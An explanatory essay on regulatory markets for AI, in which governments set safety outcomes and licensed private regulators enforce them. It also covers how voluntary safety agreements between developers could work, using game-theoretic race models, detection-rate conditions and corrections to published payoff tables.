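# Private regulators and voluntary AI safety agreements in a regulatory market

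## How a regulatory market works and where voluntary agreements fit

In a regulatory market, a government sets the safety outcomes that an industry must reach, and companies in that industry must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators that compete for customers. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield introduced the general model in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. She and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, applied it to AI in a December 2019 preprint. A heavily revised version appeared in the journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026.

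In a voluntary safety agreement, developers (the companies that build AI systems) promise one another to follow stated safety practices. Only signatories that break the promise face a penalty. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, suggested combining these agreements with a regulatory market, so that private regulators would enforce the developers' promises to each other as well as the government's demands.

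### Who does what, and in what order

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a system in which the government first decides what result it wants. The result can be set as a number, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that have an unjustifiable disparate impact on a protected group. Businesses and non-profits then apply for licences to regulate, and each must show that its way of regulating would produce that result. The government licenses several of them, because the system depends on competition, and requires every developer in the field to sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay for its services.

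From then on the private regulator does much of what a government agency would otherwise do. It writes requirements, monitors whether the developer meets them and penalises violations. Its authority comes partly from the contract and partly from the government, which authorises it to impose requirements and collect fines. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to build tools that agencies rarely build for themselves. Their example is a bank regulator that uses machine learning to sample and audit transactions automatically.

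The government regulates the private regulators. It might audit a random sample of transactions from all the banks under one regulator to see how much money laundering got through. If the results are poor, it can attach conditions to the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it. Hadfield and Clark think this is easier than direct regulation, because an agency would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

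Developers may switch regulators, but the licence is supposed to stop them from shopping for the most lenient one. Every regulator must achieve the government's outcome to stay in business, so regulators compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how much safety they deliver. This works only if the government can tell when a regulator is falling short. Hadfield and Clark accept this, and name collusion between regulators and their customers as a risk of the design.

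The same regulator can also work in many countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven firms that check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups alike. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one puts test cases before a panel of people, like a jury. One country might license all seven, while another distrusts the panel and licenses only the other six. A developer then picks a regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to sell, and governments don't have to agree on the rules.

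### From an outcome to a requirement

Drones with facial recognition illustrate how the government and a private regulator would divide the work. The government might cap the likelihood that a malicious user gains access to the software, and require the drone to identify people from different demographic groups about equally well. It would leave the private regulator to turn those outcomes into specific requirements, such as particular cybersecurity features and an audit of accuracy for each group. The regulator might also set up a channel for the public to report suspicious drone behaviour. To check the regulator, the government could itself try to break into the algorithms or the data.

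The preprint *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) gives a narrower and more technical drone example. The danger is an adversarial attack, a small, deliberate change to an input that makes an AI system misread it. In one well-known demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda very slightly and the system labelled it a gibbon with near certainty. A government could limit how often such attacks succeed against drones in service. A private regulator could then require every developer to test its model before deployment against a secret collection of attacks, so that nobody can prepare for the exact test. Defences against these attacks are expensive and can make a drone worse at its job. A regulator that found a cheaper defence and still met the government's limit would win customers, which is the kind of competition the scheme is meant to encourage.

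For the most capable AI models, the 2026 article uses a different example, the risk that someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon. Developers would have to hire a licensed firm for red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A government-appointed expert group would license firms whose methods justify high confidence that a model does not add to what non-state actors can already do. The group would also decide what "high confidence" means, case by case at first, though Hadfield and Clark expect more specific criteria to follow with experience. Until then, the outcome depends largely on expert judgement, which is much harder to audit than an accident rate.

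### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark justify this division of work by two failings in the way governments now approach AI.

Hadfield and Clark call the first a technical deficit, meaning that the rules do not specify what a developer's system has to do. Under Canada's toy regulations, by contrast, a soft toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of contact with a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Laws and guidelines on AI call for systems that are "fair" or "robust" but contain no such test. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with high-risk systems to assess and manage the risks, and the main US government framework, which is voluntary, encourages companies to do the same. Neither specifies how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies will fix this,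 because the work requires expensive research and scarce engineers.

Hadfield and Clark's own survey contains a partial counter-example. A Chinese standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. So a state can set numerical thresholds quickly, but they note that nobody yet knows how these thresholds affect the quality and cost of the systems.

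The democratic deficit appears when governments leave the missing detail to industry. Private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write much of it, and their technical committees consist mostly of experts from the companies that will use the standards. Private standards were acceptable for steam boilers, which the Franklin Institute, a private body, covered in 1836, because no one disputed that boilers should be safe. But people disagree about what counts as unfair discrimination by an algorithm, and legislatures and courts normally settle such questions. Reading the standards also costs money. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, on terms that forbade them to share the text.

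In a regulatory market, elected governments choose the outcome and specialists under commercial pressure find the method, though the choice of method can be partly political. For example, a statistical test and a jury-style panel reflect different ideas of fair treatment, so a regulator that chooses between them makes part of the political decision. The government can veto a method by refusing the licence, but it has to understand the method well enough to know when to do so.

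The basic model has hardly changed since the 2019 preprint, but the argument for it has. The preprint relied on the gap between corporate and public funding and on the need to coordinate across borders. In 2017, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation had a total budget of about $6 billion. The 2026 article centres on the two deficits, adds a survey of AI rules in Europe, the United States, Britain and China, and replaces the detailed drone prototype with the red-teaming case. It also omits a passage relevant to voluntary agreements, on how a regulatory market might begin without any government.

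### Auditors, standards bodies and company policies

Several existing institutions resemble a private regulator, and it is easy to mix them up.

A hired auditor checks a company against rules that someone else wrote. Clark and Hadfield describe an international programme for medical devices in which manufacturers pay private organisations for a single audit, and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept the report. By August 2018 it covered 2,711 manufacturers. The programme comes close to a regulatory market because it has paying customers and competing auditors under public supervision, but the participating governments set the standards and may prescribe them in detail. In AI, non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research already test models at developers' invitation, but they have no licence to regulate the developers or power to fine them.

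Standards bodies such as ISO and the engineers' association IEEE write rules but cannot require companies to adopt them. In a regulatory market, a developer could choose IEEE's rules over a competing body's, provided they achieved the outcomes set by the government, but it would have to choose one set of rules.

A company's own safety policy is even further from a regulatory market. The company writes the policy, tests its own systems against it and judges the results, using staff who answer to its executives and board. Hadfield and Clark want to move at least some of that work to independent firms.

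*Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield used to direct, reports on an April 2024 workshop where 33 experts discussed the question. They found that governments still needed clearer safety goals and more expertise, that licensing and insurance systems were missing, and that someone should run pilot projects. The institute nevertheless calls the idea "no longer just theoretical", and points to TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company that worked with an outside firm to evaluate its customer-service AI. But TELUS hired the firm without any licence or compulsory purchase being involved, so the example is little evidence of whether the full scheme would work. Legislators have also taken an interest. Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* presents California's SB 813, as introduced, as a version of the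 proposal. Clark and Hadfield, who wrote the proposal, have a stake in the field. Clark works at an AI developer, and Hadfield's curriculum vitae (Hadfield, 2026) lists her as a senior advisor to Fathom, which promotes the idea.

### Adding promises between developers

Everything described so far is compulsory for the developer. Clark and Hadfield also considered voluntary arrangements in the preprint, and one of their examples shows that a voluntary commitment can be binding once made. After a fire at one garment factory in Bangladesh in 2012 and the collapse of another in 2013, European clothing retailers created an accord on building safety. No retailer had to join, but those that did accepted outside arbitration over their commitments.

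The passage that the 2026 article omits applies similar thinking to AI. Clark and Hadfield wrote that if legislators did nothing, drone companies could voluntarily form a consortium to stand in temporarily for the government. The consortium would set criteria, authorise private regulators and plan to hand its role over to a public agency later.

Bova and his co-authors propose adding voluntary agreements alongside the compulsory targets. Suppose a government sets a target that limits how often attacks on drones may succeed, and every drone maker must meet it. Three of the makers also promise each other to test any new navigation model for an extra month before releasing it. The private regulators already have access to these companies, so they also check whether the companies keep this promise, and penalise any signatory that releases a model early. A fourth maker that didn't sign isn't bound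 by the agreement but must still meet the government target.

Bova and colleagues make three claims about voluntary safety agreements, one of which connects them to regulatory markets. They argue that a regulatory market would make these agreements more credible. A promise to be careful is worth little if nobody can check whether signatories keep it. A regulatory market is meant to produce regulators that are good at spotting unsafe conduct, so signatories that cheat would be more likely to get caught.

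Bova and colleagues also argue that agreements can raise safety without over-regulation, which in this literature means requiring safety work when the resulting delay does more harm than the work prevents. This claim rests on a 2022 model by Han and others, in which developers race to build a new AI capability. Paying private regulators generously makes them more vigilant, but in Bova and colleagues' model it also increases over-regulation, so a government may prefer to pay less and rely partly on agreements.

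Bova and colleagues warn that voluntary agreements ignore externalities and, where externalities exist, cannot replace government targets that apply to everyone.

An externality is a harm to people who had no part in the decision or agreement that caused it, such as the sleep neighbours lose when a bar plays loud music until three in the morning. For AI, Bova and colleagues mention misinformation and the disruption of critical infrastructure. If a developer releases a model that helps an attacker shut down a power grid, the households that lose power may never have used the model, and they had no say in what precautions the developers promised one another. Two developers could keep their agreement fully and still have agreed on too little, because each considered only its own losses. A government can take the households' losses into account when it sets a target.

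*Both Eyes Open* suggests all of this in a few sentences of its discussion section, under a heading about reducing the cost to governments, but does not include it in the model that the rest of the paper analyses. In that model, a developer can choose to be safe always, never, or only when it faces a competent regulator, but it cannot sign an agreement. The simulations therefore do not test the paper's further suggestion that the two policies together could help remove the situations in which competition pushes developers into risks they would jointly rather avoid. Bova and colleagues also do not say which regulator would decide that a signatory had broken the agreement. Developers in a regulatory market choose their own regulators, so the three drone makers might well have three different ones.

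## Why competing developers would sign a safety agreement

A developer that promises to be careful gives up speed, and a rival that promised nothing may reach the market first, so developers need a reason to sign. The main attempt to supply one is a series of mathematical models by The Anh Han of Teesside University, a co-author of *Both Eyes Open*, and several colleagues. They first modelled a race in which nobody punishes careless developers, then added punishment for every developer that skips safety work, and finally allowed developers to make promises.

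### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes two developers racing to dominate a market with a new AI system, such as two of the drone makers from the earlier example working on navigation software. Reaching the goal takes W steps. In each round, a developer can either pay a cost c to do its safety work and advance one step, or skip the work and advance s steps. If s is 1.5, a developer that always skips it covers 100 steps in about 67 rounds. Products already on sale bring in a small income b each round, which the developers divide in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a much larger prize B, which developers share if they finish together.

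A developer that skips safety work also risks its own gains. If it is unsafe throughout, it has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster that wipes them out. If it is unsafe half the time, that probability is p_r/2. The calculation excludes harm to the public.

Han and colleagues measure success by the average gain per round, so a prize won after 67 rounds is worth more than the same prize won after 100. If finishing early had no value in itself, two unsafe developers would share the same prize as two safe ones but risk losing it, so it would rarely make sense for both to hurry.

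The usual settings in these papers are a prize of 10,000, 100 steps, an income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and a speed advantage of 1.5. With a disaster probability of 0.6 and no inspectors, the formulas give a developer these average gains per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But two safe developers get a payoff of 51 each, while two unsafe developers get 31 each, so both would prefer that everyone was safe.

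### Where the dilemma zone begins and ends

The prize is so large here that b and c hardly matter, which makes the boundaries of the dilemma easy to work out. Spread the prize over the rounds that a safe developer needs, and call the amount per round one unit. Two safe developers get half a unit each. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, so each gets s/2 units, provided that it avoids a disaster, which has a probability of 1 − p_r. The pair does better by being safe when

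1/2 > (1 − p_r) × s/2, or p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For s = 1.5, this boundary is about 0.33. Below it, the developers gain more from the time saved than they lose from the risk.

To find out when developers will actually be safe, Han and colleagues do another calculation using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy those who earn more rather than work out the best response to everyone else. They simulate 100 developers that race in pairs, tend to copy more successful developers, and occasionally try a strategy at random.

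In a large population of this kind, safe conduct spreads more readily than unsafe conduct if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer gets half a unit against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, which takes the whole prize. An unsafe developer gets s units against a safe rival and s/2 against an unsafe one, again only if it avoids a disaster. Safe conduct therefore spreads when

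1/2 > (1 − p_r) × 3s/2, or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, this is about 0.78. In the dilemma zone, from 0.33 to 0.78, developers would gain as a group from acting safely, but competition leads them to act unsafely. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that they act safely, and below 0.33, they act unsafely and are better off for it. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only in the dilemma zone, at least when the race is short.

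The dilemma is harder to escape at the lower-risk end of the zone. With the same payoffs, a developer gains by cheating a safe rival only if the risk is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is about 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer would want to be safe if it were certain that its rival would be too, so a believable promise might be enough. Below 0.67, a developer gains by cheating even if it trusts its rival, so a promise also needs a penalty for breaking it.

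In a short race, watching rivals and retaliating is a poor substitute for promises. Han and colleagues tested a strategy that acts safely in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. Similar strategies sustain cooperation in many repeated games, but in a short race this one doesn't change the conditions under which developers choose safety. By the time the careful developer reacts, its rival already has a small lead, which is enough to win the prize.

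### Punishing every unsafe developer

An obvious remedy is to punish developers that skip safety work. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models developers that always act safely and slow down unsafe rivals, though doing so also slows their own work somewhat. In practice, a developer might do this by reporting a rival to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it.

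Suppose a penalty reduces the offender's speed by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3. The unsafe developer's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins the race. Other developers copy the punisher and unsafe conduct dies out, which is an improvement in the dilemma zone.

Unfortunately, efficient punishment also pushes developers towards safety when the risk is low, because a lone unsafe developer cannot survive among punishers. At a disaster probability of 0.1, two unsafe developers would average 69 per round and two safe ones only 51. The result is over-regulation, which in these models means safe conduct at a risk below 1 − 1/s, where developers would have gained more from speed. This definition counts only the developers' gains, so a race that is over-regulated for them might not be if the calculation included everyone else.

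A regulator could avoid the problem by punishing only in the dilemma zone, but it would need to know the risk and the speed advantage, and it rarely will. Han and colleagues refer to the Collingridge dilemma, named after Collingridge's 1980 book on the control of technology: the effects of a technology are hard to predict until people use it widely, and by then the technology is hard to change.

Han and colleagues also studied rewards, where safe developers help other safe developers move faster. Rewards never caused over-regulation in the simulations, so the researchers regard them as the safer choice when nobody knows the risk. But in the dilemma zone, rewards usually reduced unsafe conduct no more than punishment did, and often less. A developer that gives rewards also does worse than a safe developer that only receives them, so few developers keep giving them.

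### What a promise adds

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, try to get the benefits of punishment without knowing the risk. Bova and colleagues base their case for agreements on the 2022 paper that followed this preprint. Before the race starts, each developer can offer to act safely in every round, at some loss to itself. The agreement binds only if both developers sign, and a signatory that cheats is slowed down as a penalty.

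The model has five strategies, which in plain words are:

| Strategy | Signs? | If both have signed | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe, and punishes a cheat | Unsafe |
| Free-riding signatory | Yes | Safe, but never punishes | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Does not arise | Unsafe |
| Safe non-signatory | No | Does not arise | Safe |

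The enforcer acts safely with a partner that signs, but if the partner refuses, the enforcer skips its own safety work and races too. A developer that refuses to sign therefore can't get an easy win over a careful rival, which is what made unsafe conduct so attractive in the original race.

In the earlier figures, leaving aside the cost of signing, a developer that meets an enforcer at a risk of 0.6 gets 51 if it signs and keeps its word, but only 31 if it refuses. If its rival refuses, it gets 31 either way, so signing can only help. At a risk of 0.1, two signatories get 51 each and two developers without an agreement get 69 each, so developers do better not to sign.

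Each developer now compares a race in which both are safe with a race in which both are unsafe. The same comparison gave the lower boundary, 1 − 1/s, so what is best for each developer is also best for the pair. The regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk, because developers sign when the risk makes signing worthwhile. The developers do need some idea of the risk, or enough experience to see which strategy works better.

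The incentive to sign depends on the enforcers' threat to be unsafe themselves. If they stayed careful whatever their rivals did, an open risk-taker would get 61 against them at a risk of 0.6, more than the 51 it could get by signing. To carry out this threat in the drone example, the signatories would have to skip their extra month of testing whenever they competed with the fourth maker. A company might find it hard to announce such a policy, and the people living under the drones might object to it.

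### Which strategy prevails

Han and colleagues simulated the agreement with the settings already described. The penalty reduced a cheat's speed by 1 and the enforcer's by either 0.3, which they treat as efficient punishment, or 1, which they treat as inefficient.

With both kinds of punishment, open risk-takers prevailed when the risk was low, and enforcers prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risks, starting in the upper part of the zone, most developers refused to sign but acted safely anyway. An observer could therefore infer little about an industry's safety from a short list of signatories, because developers decline to sign both when the risk is low and when they are already careful.

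In simulations without agreements, there was over-regulation across much of the low-risk zone when punishing others set enforcers back only a little, and a lot of unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone when it set them back a lot. Letting developers choose whether to sign reduced both problems. At low risk, they could stay out and take the risk openly. In the dilemma zone, enforcers did better than open risk-takers even if punishing cheats set them back a lot, because they could race non-signatories on equal terms without punishing them.

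Some cheats remained in the population when punishing them also slowed the enforcer. An enforcer that gives up a full unit of speed stops completely, while the cheat slows to 0.5, a third of its normal speed, and still finishes first. Han and colleagues conclude that signatories need an effective way to punish those who break their word, and suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as one possibility.

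The benefit also varied with risk and was largest at moderate risk. At a risk of 0.6, agreements reduced unsafe conduct for most combinations of penalty and cost. At 0.75 and 0.9, punishment alone already made safe conduct dominant, so agreements added little.

In another version, which is closer to the idea of a private regulator, an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations slows any signatory that cheats. Developers no longer punish each other, so there are no enforcers. Han and colleagues tried penalties of 1 and 0.5, and the results resembled those for punishment by rivals. Sanctions on all unsafe developers caused over-regulation at low risk. Sanctions on cheating signatories alone improved safety in the dilemma zone without affecting the low-risk zone. The smaller penalty caused less over-regulation but also improved safety less.

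The institution in this model catches every developer that breaks the agreement, at no cost. A private regulator would miss some unsafe conduct and would want to be paid, so the simulation shows what enforcement could achieve if those two problems were solved.

### More developers, and developers that plan

Han and colleagues extended the original race, but not the agreement, to larger groups. With N developers, the lower boundary of the dilemma zone stays at 1 − 1/s, but the upper boundary becomes 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. The upper boundary is 0.78 for two developers, as before, and about 0.94 for five, so with five the dilemma covers almost every risk above 0.33. The zone widens because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones.

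Larger groups therefore need an agreement more, but it is less clear that they could make one work. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more developers and leave agreements among them to future research. The developers would have to decide what happens when one company refuses to sign. If its refusal releases everyone else, any single company can block the agreement. If the others remain bound, they face a faster rival, and the company that refused no longer faces the threat that made signing attractive.

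*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It applies a model with several AI companies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. In the model, these audits affect how much effort a company puts into safety but not how fast it develops AI, and a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. If audits made safety research more productive, companies would respond to the lower risk by developing AI faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. Han's model cannot produce this result because its developers have only two options, and the safe one is always slow.

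Another simplification is that developers copy successful rivals. This makes sense in a population of 100 developers that race repeatedly, but a handful of large companies with their own strategists are more likely to plan ahead. They would also have trouble learning about rare disasters by watching who does well, since a reckless company may look successful for years.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that plan ahead. Each can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and can see the other's progress. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own strategy.

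When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When the risk is high, the firms hold back. In the middle range, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect from each other. These ranges resemble the three zones in Han's model, although here the firms sign no agreement and no regulator penalizes them. An agreement might be useful in the middle range, mainly because each firm would then know what to expect from the other.

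In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other because each can respond to what the other does. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival notices, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. Even so, their result is more hopeful than the conclusion about speed pledges in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, though the models differ in more than the number of companies. It would be unwise to rely on either as a forecast.

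In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster harms both firms, whereas in Han's basic model it harms only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues tested whether this matters by making a safe developer lose some or all of its gains when its rival causes a disaster. In a short race, the boundaries of the dilemma zone did not move, because a safe developer that has lost the race to an unsafe one has very few gains left to lose.

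### Long races and ordinary fines

The length of the race makes much more difference. All the agreement simulations model a short race, in which the final prize far outweighs the income from current products. Han and colleagues also examined a race of a million steps, where the prize is so distant that this income matters more. In the long race, the speed advantage has no effect on whether developers as a group prefer safety, and retaliation starts to work because a developer has plenty of time to respond to an unsafe rival.

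In the long race with no inspectors and the usual income and safety cost, developers as a group benefit from safety only if the risk is above 0.5. But developers that start out safe and then copy their rival prevail over unsafe ones whenever the risk is above 0.25. When the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers are more careful than is good for their profits, and an agreement to be safe would not help them. A company that already earns a lot from its existing products may be closer to this situation than to the short race.

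The form of the penalty also matters. In the agreement model, a penalty reduces speed, and a developer that cheats and loses 1 unit of speed ends up slower than one that was safe all along. Regulators more often impose fines. In the original race model, inspectors may catch an unsafe developer and take its income for that round, which is similar to a fine. In a short race, the prize is so much larger than this income that losing it changes none of the boundaries, even if the developer also loses its income in later rounds. A fine would have to be comparable in size to the prize to have the same effect as a delay.

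Bova and colleagues keep delay as the penalty in their model of a regulatory market, where an unsafe developer that gets caught must slow down to a fraction of the safe speed. The model does not cover whether a private regulator could legally order a company to slow down for breaking a promise to its competitors.

### What people do in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of the race on human players. They paired participants recruited online and asked each one to run a company. Unsafe development moved a company forward 1.5 steps per round instead of 1 and also earned it more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The winner got a prize of 100 but could lose everything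 in a setback. For a player who had been unsafe throughout, the probability of a setback was 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the group.

The analysis covered 338 people. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would act more safely at 0.9 than at 0.6, but they found no significant difference. People often chose unsafe development even at 0.9. This fits poorly with the race model, in which 0.6 falls inside the dilemma zone and 0.9 above it. However, the prize in the experiment was smaller relative to the income from each round, so the model's boundaries may not apply exactly.

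The rival's last move had a clearer effect. When two players were level and the participant had just been safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the participant would be unsafe next. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Both findings need to be replicated, because they come from exploratory work that Fernández Domingos and Han did after their original predictions failed. If the findings hold up, they lend some support to one assumption of the agreement model, that developers will respond to unsafe conduct with unsafe conduct of their own.

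Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the data. It fitted best when players were only slightly more likely to imitate strategies that earned more. In the agreement simulations, earnings influence imitation much more strongly. Han and colleagues got similar results across a hundredfold range of values for this influence, but the experiment's best match lies outside that range. The two games have different payoffs, so the values aren't strictly comparable, but real players may well respond less to earnings than the simulated developers do.

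The available experiment on groups of more than two used language models instead of people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had AI models play the race in groups of up to five. It found no consistent effect of adding competitors, and the patterns differed between models. Some models repeated the rules correctly but still lost track of the state of the game or miscalculated their expected payoffs, so their choices are poor evidence of what a company would do.

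None of these players could sign an agreement, and Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments among the things to test next. The closest evidence comes from older experiments, cited by Han and colleagues, in which commitments encouraged people to cooperate. Chen and Komorita (1994) studied contributions to a public good, and Cherry and McEvoy (2013) studied environmental agreements. Everyone in those games could see which choice was best for the group, but AI developers would often have to decide whether to sign before anyone knew if the race was in the dilemma zone.

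## How the chance of being caught makes an agreement credible

In Han and colleagues' model of agreements, cheating is always detected. Real inspectors miss some violations, so a company tempted to break its promise will weigh the gain from cheating undetected against the loss from being caught.

Let q be the detection rate, the probability that the regulator discovers the breach. Suppose cheating leaves a signatory better off by G if the regulator misses it and worse off by L if the regulator finds it, both compared with keeping the promise. On average, cheating then brings in (1 − q) × G − q × L. A signatory that goes by this average keeps its word when the total is zero or less, which means when

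q ≥ G/(G + L).

Suppose a drone maker would gain $30 million by skipping the extra month of testing it promised. If getting caught would leave it $20 million worse off, the chance of being caught, q, must be at least 30/(30 + 20), or 0.6, to deter it. If getting caught would leave it $70 million worse off, 0.3 is enough. These losses are net of the gain from cheating, so a company that keeps the $30 million and pays a $50 million fine is down $20 million. A fine below $30 million would leave the company better off for having cheated, even if it was caught.

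The condition can also stop holding after everyone has signed. Suppose the $70 million loss is a $100 million fine minus a $30 million gain from early release. If a new contract raises that gain to $60 million, the net loss shrinks to $40 million and the detection rate needed to deter cheating doubles to 0.6, even though the regulator is as good at detection as before. An agreement that only just deters cheating in ordinary times may therefore fail when early release is most valuable.

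### What the other signatory has to believe

The detection rate also matters to a company that keeps the agreement. In Han's race, at a disaster probability of 0.6, a developer that signs and keeps its word averages a payoff of 51 per round if its partner is honest, but only 0.6 if its partner cheats and nobody notices. If it refuses to sign and both companies race, it averages 31. Without detection, signing is worthwhile only if the developer thinks its partner is more than about 60 per cent likely to be honest.

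A developer can't see its partner's intentions, but it can estimate what the partner would gain and lose by cheating, and whether the regulator is likely enough to catch a breach to deter it. Suppose the partner will comply only if the detection rate is at least 0.3, and the developer thinks the rate is 0.2. The developer will then expect the partner to cheat and may refuse to sign. If it refuses, the agreement fails even if the actual rate is 0.6. A regulator therefore does little to make an agreement credible unless outsiders can judge how good it is at catching breaches.

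Developers in a regulatory market choose their own regulators, which complicates voluntary safety agreements. A drone maker deciding whether to sign one needs confidence that the regulator its competitor chose and pays would catch violations, but it may know very little about that regulator.

Bova and colleagues avoid the problem in their model by letting developers see how much effort a regulator has put into detection before they decide how safe to be. They admit that nobody knows what detection rate to expect. They suggest estimating it from the reliability of current audits in related sectors, but worry that the answer might come too late for a government to change course.

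The chance of being caught is harder to estimate when an agreement succeeds. If few signatories cheat, there are few breaches to find, so an excellent regulator and a useless one will have much the same record. Bova and colleagues suggest judging regulators partly by whether they notice small departures from safety norms. This works only if the methods that detect small departures also detect dangerous ones.

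### Detection in the race

The model of a regulatory market gives a rough idea of how much detection would be enough. It covers compulsory oversight, so the regulator can punish any unsafe developer, but its payoffs are also useful for analysing agreements. In an example with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a disaster probability of 0.6, the regulator catches an unsafe developer with probability q and slows it to half the safe speed. A caught developer still has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival and no longer risks a disaster. If both developers are unsafe and the regulator catches only one, the other wins at full speed.

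As in the previous section, one unit is the prize spread over the rounds that a safe developer needs. Leaving out the small safety cost and the income from existing products, Bova and colleagues' payoff table, with one correction explained below, becomes:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0.67q |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.6(1 − q) + 0.33q | 0.3(1 − q²) + 0.17q² |

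As before, safe conduct spreads if its row has the larger sum. Bova and colleagues do not print these sums, but they can be calculated from the table. Without detection, the safe row adds up to 0.5 and the unsafe row to 0.9, so unsafe conduct spreads. At a detection rate of 0.6, the safe row adds up to about 0.90 and the unsafe row to 0.69, so safe conduct spreads. The change happens at a detection rate of about 0.4.

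Most of the change comes from the safe developer's payoff against an unsafe rival, which rises from 0 to 0.4 because the regulator often slows the rival down and lets the safe developer win. The unsafe developer's payoffs fall by much less, from 0.6 to 0.44 against a safe rival and from 0.3 to 0.25 against an unsafe one.

The same figures can be put into the earlier condition for keeping a promise. Against an honest partner, a signatory gets 0.5 by keeping its word, 0.6 by cheating unnoticed and 0.33 if the regulator catches it cheating. The gain from cheating unnoticed, G, is therefore 0.1 and the loss from being caught, L, is 0.17, so keeping the agreement is the better choice from a detection rate, q, of about 0.38. From 0.45 upwards, a developer that trusts the regulator can sign in good faith without trusting its partner, because even if the partner cheats, the developer's payoff of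 0.67q exceeds the 0.3 it would get in an open race.

But these rates apply when the risk of disaster is 0.6. Cheating is more attractive when the risk is lower, so the detection rate needed to make honesty the better choice rises to 0.6 at a risk of 0.5 and to 0.71 at a risk of 0.4.

These sums don't match Bova and colleagues' 2023 preprint, which omits the speed advantage, s, from the payoff for an unsafe developer facing a safe rival. Without s, the table no longer reduces to Han's original race when detection is zero, and the switch at a risk of 0.6 would come at 0.26 instead of 0.4. The text also reverses the two inequalities that mark the edges of the dilemma zone. It has developers choosing safety when the probability of avoiding a disaster is above 1/(3s), but the correct condition is below 1/(3s). The 2024 version in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* contains both errors.

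They look like printing errors rather than faults in the simulations. The same passage correctly says that developers are safe when the risk is high enough, and the corrected table gives a result close to the best detection rate that Bova and colleagues report. A smaller inconsistency is that a footnote says two unsafe developers who are both caught are stopped completely, while the table lets them continue slowly. Following the footnote would move the switch only from 0.41 to 0.38.

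### Too much detection, and the choice of penalty

Bova and colleagues found that a detection rate of about 0.6 best matched developers' behaviour to what was good for them as a group. With s restored, their table shows why a higher rate can do harm. For a speed advantage of 1.5, safety is collectively better only above a risk of 0.33. The level of risk at which developers actually become safe depends on detection:

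| Detection rate | Developers become safe above a risk of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0 (they are always safe) |

When the chance of being caught is 0.6, most of the dilemma zone disappears. At 0.7, the regulator also deters developers from skipping safety work when their risk is between 0.22 and 0.33, even though they would have gained more from speed. At 0.8, developers do the safety work even if there is no danger, which is the clearest case of over-regulation.

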